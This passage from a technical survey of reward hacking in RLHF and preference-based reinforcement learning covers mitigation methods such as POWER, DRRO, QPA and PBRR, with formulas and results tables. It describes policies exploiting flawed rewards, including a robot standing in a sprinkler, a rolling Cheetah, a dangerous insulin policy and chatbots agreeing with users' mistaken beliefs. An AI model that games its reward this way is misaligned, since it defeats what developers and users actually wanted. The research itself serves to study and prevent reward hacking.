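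In the three-option task, all lengths are 1 and the effect is easy to work out. Leaving out the common factor $\beta$, the unlucky comparison pushes C's $\theta$ up with a strength of at most $1/N$. The second part pushes it down with strength $\eta(\pi(C)-1/N)$, because C is the preferred option in only one comparison out of $N$. The policy must give C at least a 21% chance, so the downward push always wins if

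$$\eta>\frac{2+e}{N-(2+e)}.$$

With 100 comparisons, any $\eta$ above 0.05 is enough, and the best allowed policy results.

### A good option that loses once

The same bad luck can make a good option look bad. Suppose the starting policy already favours an excellent reply, but that reply loses the only comparison that includes it. Training then makes the policy worse, which Rashidinejad and Tian call Type II reward hacking. POWER does not prevent this, and they construct a task in which it loses more than 0.2 of true reward whatever the value of $\eta$.

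For this case they let the labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded outcome. At every update it moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the value at which the comparison would no longer change the policy. For a pair compared only once, that value is the probability the policy already gives to the recorded outcome. If the policy gives the winner a 27% chance, the label moves from 1 towards about 0.27, and the comparison loses its influence.

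Frequent comparisons change the policy before their labels drift far, but rare ones lose their influence before they can change it much. Rashidinejad and Tian prove for a simplified version that the trained policy stays close to the starting policy's preferences between rarely compared options and approaches the preferences in the data between frequently compared ones. A developer is therefore trusting the starting policy wherever data are scarce. If that policy favours a bad reply, a single correct comparison will barely change that preference.

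The team tested POWER and the changing labels on language models with 8 billion parameters. The preference pairs consisted of replies either from an existing dataset or from the starting policy itself. The table gives the share of replies, adjusted for length, that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Method | Small existing dataset | Small dataset, own replies | Large existing dataset | Large dataset, own replies |
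|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

The changing labels added 2 to 4 points each time. These are good results, but they do not show how often unlucky comparisons were the problem. POWER also divides by length, as SimPO does, and SimPO beat DPO in three of the four settings without any protection against rare replies.

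### Worst-case regret

POWER looks for an unfavourable reward among those that fit the data. Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead consider every reward within a certain distance of the learned one. For each prompt, the absolute changes to the replies' scores may add up to at most $\delta$.

Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst case. Here that means maximising

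$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

because the most damaging change takes the whole of $\delta$ from the policy's most common reply. The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, whichever reply it favours.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet's method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), minimises the worst-case regret instead. For each plausible reward, it compares the policy with the best policy for that same reward. The most damaging change now adds $\delta$ to a single reply that the policy neglects, and the regret becomes

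$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

Suppose three replies have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The table gives their shares, in that order, under each method.

| $\delta$ | Best worst-case reward | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 8 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% |

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove in general that if the learned reward ranks the replies correctly, minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as maximising the worst case. Both cautious methods give less true reward in that case than always choosing the top-ranked reply would.

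If the ranking is badly wrong, the exact solution gives little protection. In the earlier example, the plain reply, the helpful reply and the exploit have learned rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and the exploit's true reward is −5. A $\delta$ of 10 is just large enough to include the true reward among the plausible ones, yet the policy with the lowest worst-case regret still gives the exploit 63% of the time. This is because the plausible rewards also include ones under which the exploit is even better than its learned reward suggests, and because the calculation does not account for how rare the exploit was under the reference policy.

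In practice, nobody can list every reply, so the training algorithm adds a bonus to each sampled reply's learned reward:

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}}.$$

The bonus is largest for high-scoring replies that the policy rarely gives, which stops one high-scoring reply from displacing the others. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the bonus concentrates on such replies. The software estimates the formula from a small group of replies and increases $\delta$ as the KL divergence from the starting policy grows. This assumes that the reward becomes less reliable further from that policy.

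In the test that included the ensembles, this version reached the highest gold reward.

| Method | Peak gold reward above the start |
|---|---|
| DRRO with a growing $\delta$ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no added protection | 1.27 |
| PPO, no added protection | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| BSPO | 0.96 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The gold reward still fell if training continued long enough. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also used the gold reward model to tune DRRO's settings, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do. The comparison included no KL penalty, and the policy was small. BSPO did much better in Dai and colleagues' own tests, so these rankings depend on the setting.

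### Good replies that caution discards

Worst-case reward optimisation scored well below unprotected PPO, which shows that caution can hurt performance. The results for χPO also suggest this. It did much worse than DPO when the comparisons came from existing datasets, but about as well or slightly better when they came from the starting policy. Good replies in the existing datasets may have been far from what the starting policy would write, in which case a stricter penalty on distance would have kept the policy from learning them.

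Some discount for uncertainty is right even for someone who cares only about the average true reward. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that errors are normal and independent. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a familiar reply with a learned reward of 1 and an error variance of 0.1 has an average true reward of 0.91. An unfamiliar reply with a learned reward of 2 and an error variance of 3 has an average true reward of only 0.5, so the familiar reply is better.

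If the unfamiliar reply's error variance is only 0.5, however, its average true reward is 1.33. A developer who ranks replies by a pessimistic estimate, two standard deviations below the average, would still reject it, because its estimate is 0.18 and the familiar reply's is 0.31. This choice lowers the true reward by 0.42 points on average. That loss may be worthwhile if a bad reply could do serious harm, but it isn't worthwhile for a chatbot suggesting titles for a story.

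The theoretical guarantees for POWER and STAR are weak for behaviour outside the data. POWER's guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of any other policy, but the permitted shortfall grows with the square of a number that measures how poorly the comparisons cover that other policy. The guarantee may therefore not cover an excellent way of answering that never appears in the data. STAR's conservative value estimate has a similar limit. Bai and colleagues prove, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, that the estimate never exceeds the best return available under the learned reward, and that it is guaranteed to equal that return once the agent has tried every action in every state. Until then, the estimate can be no higher for an untried action that would have worked well than for one that would have failed.

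## Correcting the reward with new preferences

If the feeding robot's spoon has only ever approached from the front, the learned reward $-d$ and the true reward $-|d|$ fit every recorded comparison equally well, where $d$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth. A training algorithm would receive the same comparisons and reference policy if $-d$ were the true reward, so it would produce the same policy. A regulariser can keep the robot away from positions behind the mouth, but it cannot determine whether those positions are better or worse than stopping at the mouth. More generally, if the data don't show which of two untested behaviours is better, any rule for choosing between them without new information will be wrong in one of the two possible cases.

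In this example, one new comparison is enough to favour the reward $-|d|$ over $-d$. A judge sees one clip with the spoon at the mouth and another with the spoon 5 cm behind it, and prefers the first. That choice adds 5.01 to the Bradley-Terry loss of $-d$ but only 0.007 to that of $-|d|$.

Training the policy helps to find such comparisons, because it moves the policy towards behaviour that the learned reward overrates. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) bounds how much reward errors on the policy's own behaviour can distort its estimated values. If the learned reward is off by $\epsilon$ on average over the policy's long-run behaviour, and the value network adds an average error of $\alpha$, the estimated values are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)+\alpha$ on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 can become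 a value error of 1. The bound covers only the current policy, so the developer has to keep collecting preferences as the policy changes.

### Asking about recent behaviour

People can judge only so many clips, so developers often choose the ones on which several reward networks disagree most. Earlier researchers had found that this often did little better than choosing clips at random, even though it should improve the reward model overall. Hu and colleagues explain why with a simple task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. With eight comparisons in total, both methods mostly picked clips of places the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward in those places, but they did little to improve the policy. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

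Their remedy, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), draws clips at random from the agent's latest runs, usually the last 10. It also takes half of the value network's training experience from those runs, where the reward should now be most accurate. To get more training examples from each answer, it cuts each pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which both chose clips by disagreement. A program labelled the clips using the true reward. The first four rows give true returns, and the last two give success rates.

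| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58.4% | 47.0% | 65.0% | 91.6% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 79.6% | 50.0% | 84.4% | 100% |

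The walking and running results are good, but the robot-arm results are much weaker evidence because the standard deviation on the drawer task was over 40 points for every preference-based method. Good questions also can't make up for having too few of them. With 5,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, QPA's return on the humanoid task was only 79.

The choice of clips seems to matter by itself. Adding only that change to PEBBLE considerably improved its results on three walking and running tasks, and performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the agent's whole history instead. But the resulting reward may be accurate only locally. McKinney and colleagues had found that rewards learned mostly from good running guided new agents poorly, so a developer who wants to reuse the reward may still need clips of other behaviour.

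### Asking until the candidates agree

A developer who knows where the reward will be used can choose questions for that setting. The usual criterion, information gain, favours the question that most reduces uncertainty about the reward's parameters, even though some of those parameters may never affect behaviour.

Suppose four candidate rewards for the feeding robot are equally likely. They differ in whether the spoon should stop at the mouth or go past it, and in how bad it is to touch the ceiling, which the robot will never reach. A question about either point rules out two candidates, so both questions have the same information gain. But the two candidates left after the mouth question always rank the robot's possible behaviours in the same order, while after the ceiling question, two candidates drawn at random with replacement still agree on the order only half the time.

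Ellis and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ measure how alike two candidate rewards are, for example by the negative of their EPIC distance. The rule chooses the question $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q|Q,R_w)\,P(q|Q,R_{w'})\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q|Q,R_w)\big]},$$

where $q$ runs over the possible answers and the averages are over candidates that fit the answers so far. This is the expected similarity of two candidates after the answer arrives. With $f$ equal to 1 for matching rankings and 0 otherwise, the question about the mouth scores 1 and the one about the ceiling 0.5. Once all the candidates rank behaviour alike, no further question can raise the score, and the developer can stop asking.

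In one test, the developer wanted a feeding reward for one model of robot arm but could ask questions only about another. In a second, the questions compared comments on a veterinary forum, but the reward had to rate writing on a philosophy forum. In both tests, rewards learned from questions chosen with the new rule matched the true rewards better than those learned using information gain. However, the answers were simulated, and the rewards had few parameters, such as the spoon's target position or the weights of 11 text features. Keeping a representative set of candidate rewards is much harder when each is a large neural network, and Ellis and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

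### Repairing a reward instead of learning a new one

Often someone has already written a reward that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep that reward and learn only a correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with $g=0$ and repeats four steps:

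1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record $k$ runs of that policy and $k$ runs of a reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each of the $k^2$ pairs that contain one run of each policy.
4. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

The reference policy provides runs to compare with those of the current policy, and training does not keep the new policy close to the reference. If the current policy is exploiting the reward, even a mediocre reference run may look better, in which case the comparison exposes the exploit.

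Write $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a run $\tau$. Let $D^+$ be the comparisons that the written reward already ranks as the judge does, and $D^-$ the rest. The loss for $g$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss of the corrected reward. The $D^+$ term discourages changes where the written reward was already right. The $D^-$ term discourages raising the preferred run's reward, so the loss favours fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the rejected run's reward. This suits written rewards that overvalue bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think is the problem in most known cases of reward hacking. The weights on both terms shrink as $D^+$ grows, so enough comparisons can override the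 assumption that the written reward errs in this way.

### Why the plain loss left tomatoes dry

The tomato-watering gridworld shows what the extra terms do. The true reward increases the first time the robot visits each of nine tomatoes, but the written reward also increases when the robot stands in the sprinkler. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes. Suppose a judge prefers a reference run to a sprinkler run. The table uses invented figures to show two corrections that give the same Bradley-Terry loss.

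| Run | True return | Written reward | Raise the preferred run | Lower the rejected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in the sprinkler | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Water the reference policy's three tomatoes | 3 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| Water the other six | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raising the learned reward of the preferred run makes the next policy copy the reference policy. Lowering the learned reward of the rejected run makes the next policy go to the other six tomatoes, although no judge has seen a run that does this. The $D^-$ term adds a penalty of $20^2=400$ times its weight to the first correction and no penalty to the second.

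In the experiment, the correction learned with the plain loss similarly gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the trained policy copied it without exploring the tomatoes on the other side of the grid. With the extra terms, PBRR learned faster and more steadily in all four tasks. Either term was enough by itself in the gridworld and in traffic control. In pandemic control, performance fell most without the $D^+$ term, and in glucose control it fell most without the $D^-$ term.

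Two other methods failed in the gridworld. The first learned a reward from scratch. Even after 1,800 comparisons, this reward gave the robot credit every time it entered a tomato's square, so the robot stayed at one tomato. The second method corrected the written reward but compared only runs from the current policy. In those runs, the robot passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler, and judges preferred the runs that watered more of them. The correction raised the reward around those three, and the robot never looked for the rest. Comparing only recent runs can therefore leave a policy stuck when all of those runs are poor.

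### The cost and benefit of repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the four control tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, with a harder gridworld layout. A program used the true reward, with some random error, to label complete runs, or thirds of runs in the glucose task. The last column compares PBRR's true return with that of the other methods, averaged over three training runs.

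| Task | Recorded runs per round | Comparisons per round | PBRR's true return after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 38 | 361 | Highest |
| Traffic | 38 | 361 | Level with a reward learned from scratch |
| Glucose | 78 | 1,521 | Highest |
| Pandemic | 158 | 6,241 | Highest |

By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks and always did better than the reference policy. Collecting the preferences may take less effort than answering 361 separate comparisons, since a person who could rank the 38 runs in order would answer them all at once.

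One alternative used regularisation alone, with Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalties and the original written reward. It needed no comparisons. PBRR did better, even though the team used the true return to choose the alternative's settings. This is consistent with the earlier results for those penalties, because three of the four reference policies here were deliberately weak. PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which would be nearly useless for a penalty. However, PBRR requires the developer to train a new policy every round and find people to judge the runs.

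A developer with a strong reference policy may get most of the benefit from the penalty. Repairing the reward is more attractive when no such policy exists.

The repaired rewards still contained errors. New policies trained on them did well in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, but in the glucose task the true return eventually fell when training ran much longer than it had during repair. PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose the current policy earns a true return of 5, the reference policy earns 3, and an untried policy would earn 9 but its written reward is too low. The judge prefers the current policy to the reference, and the reward already ranks them in that order, so PBRR makes no correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that the final policy is at least as good as the reference, assuming unlimited, error-free comparisons based on regret.

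### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so it would be useful to get more from the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes refitting the reward model with more weight on comparisons between replies that the current policy is likely to give. If the pairs came from the reference policy, the weight for replies $y^+$ and $y^-$ to prompt $x$ is

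$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

If the current policy gives one reply in a pair three times as often as before and the other twice as often, the pair counts six times as much in the loss. With unlimited data, the average weighted loss equals the average loss on new pairs from the current policy, so a network that cannot fit every reply will mainly fit the ones this policy tends to give.

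With long replies, a few weights would be enormous and the rest close to zero, so the team raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Because the resulting weights are nearly equal, they correct only a little of the distribution shift.

In the experiments, the team trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward, and continued training from there for one or two more stages. At each new stage, they also replaced the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy, a change that Ackermann and colleagues later studied as reference resets. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the full three-stage method won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.9% for one trained with ordinary PPO.

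| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed KL penalty | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new reference policy at each stage | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference policy accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Refitting the reward probably adds something, but how much is uncertain because repeated runs in the main test had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The team also tuned the weight of the ordinary KL penalty. This improved PPO, but not to the level of the full method, whose own penalty weight they left at its default.

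The method needs a few extra rounds of reward training but no extra labels. It also needs the probability of every recorded reply under the policy that generated it, so it cannot be used with many public datasets. Because it can only reweight existing comparisons, it could not correct the feeding robot's reward if no clip showed the spoon behind the mouth.

### Repeated rounds with language models

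Chatbot developers can instead collect new comparisons after each round of training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this reduces overoptimisation. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and used it to train a policy with 410 million parameters.

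The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting policy. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every variant the team tried still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The fourth round also did much better than the first when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons. Both rounds then used the same number of labels, so the difference must come from which replies the labels covered. The pooled result could still be due simply to having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, though extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns.

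Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one. By the fourth round, when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy gave the best and most reliable results. When the team continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then the policy's replies had become much less varied, which leaves few alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce. A better reward may therefore not repair a policy that has already overoptimised, which is a reason to keep an earlier copy.

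Wolf and colleagues used a very small KL weight of 0.0001 throughout and did not compare new labels with a heavier penalty. A distance of 200 nats is far beyond what most developers would allow, so a stronger penalty or early stopping could have prevented the first round's collapse without new labels. But these measures could not have improved the reward model's rankings of the optimised policies' replies, as the new labels did.

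### Exploits that judges cannot see

New comparisons correct an exploit only if the judge prefers the intended behaviour. People are sometimes better at this than the programs that replace them in experiments. Hu and colleagues collected 100 human preferences for the Cheetah robot, whose programmed reward depends only on forward speed. The program ranked a clip of the robot lying back while drifting forwards above one of it standing still, a ranking people would normally reject. The robot trained on human preferences ran more naturally, while the one trained on the program's preferences sometimes rolled over.

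The sprinkler is harder to catch because it makes every tomato look watered. In PBRR's tests, the labelling program had data on which tomatoes were really wet, but a person who saw the same picture as the robot could easily prefer the sprinkler run. The written reward also scores that run higher, so the comparison would go into $D^+$, and the term meant to protect correct rewards would help keep the exploit's reward high.

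In the traffic task, a judge shown only the motorway would see cars moving freely and miss the queue on the ramps. A judge who saw only a patient's bills would approve of the cheap, dangerous insulin policy. A chatbot's judge who shares the user's mistaken belief will keep choosing the reply that agrees with it, however many rounds of comparisons the developer runs. In these cases it would help to give the judge better information, such as a view of the ramps, the patient's glucose record or a reliable source.
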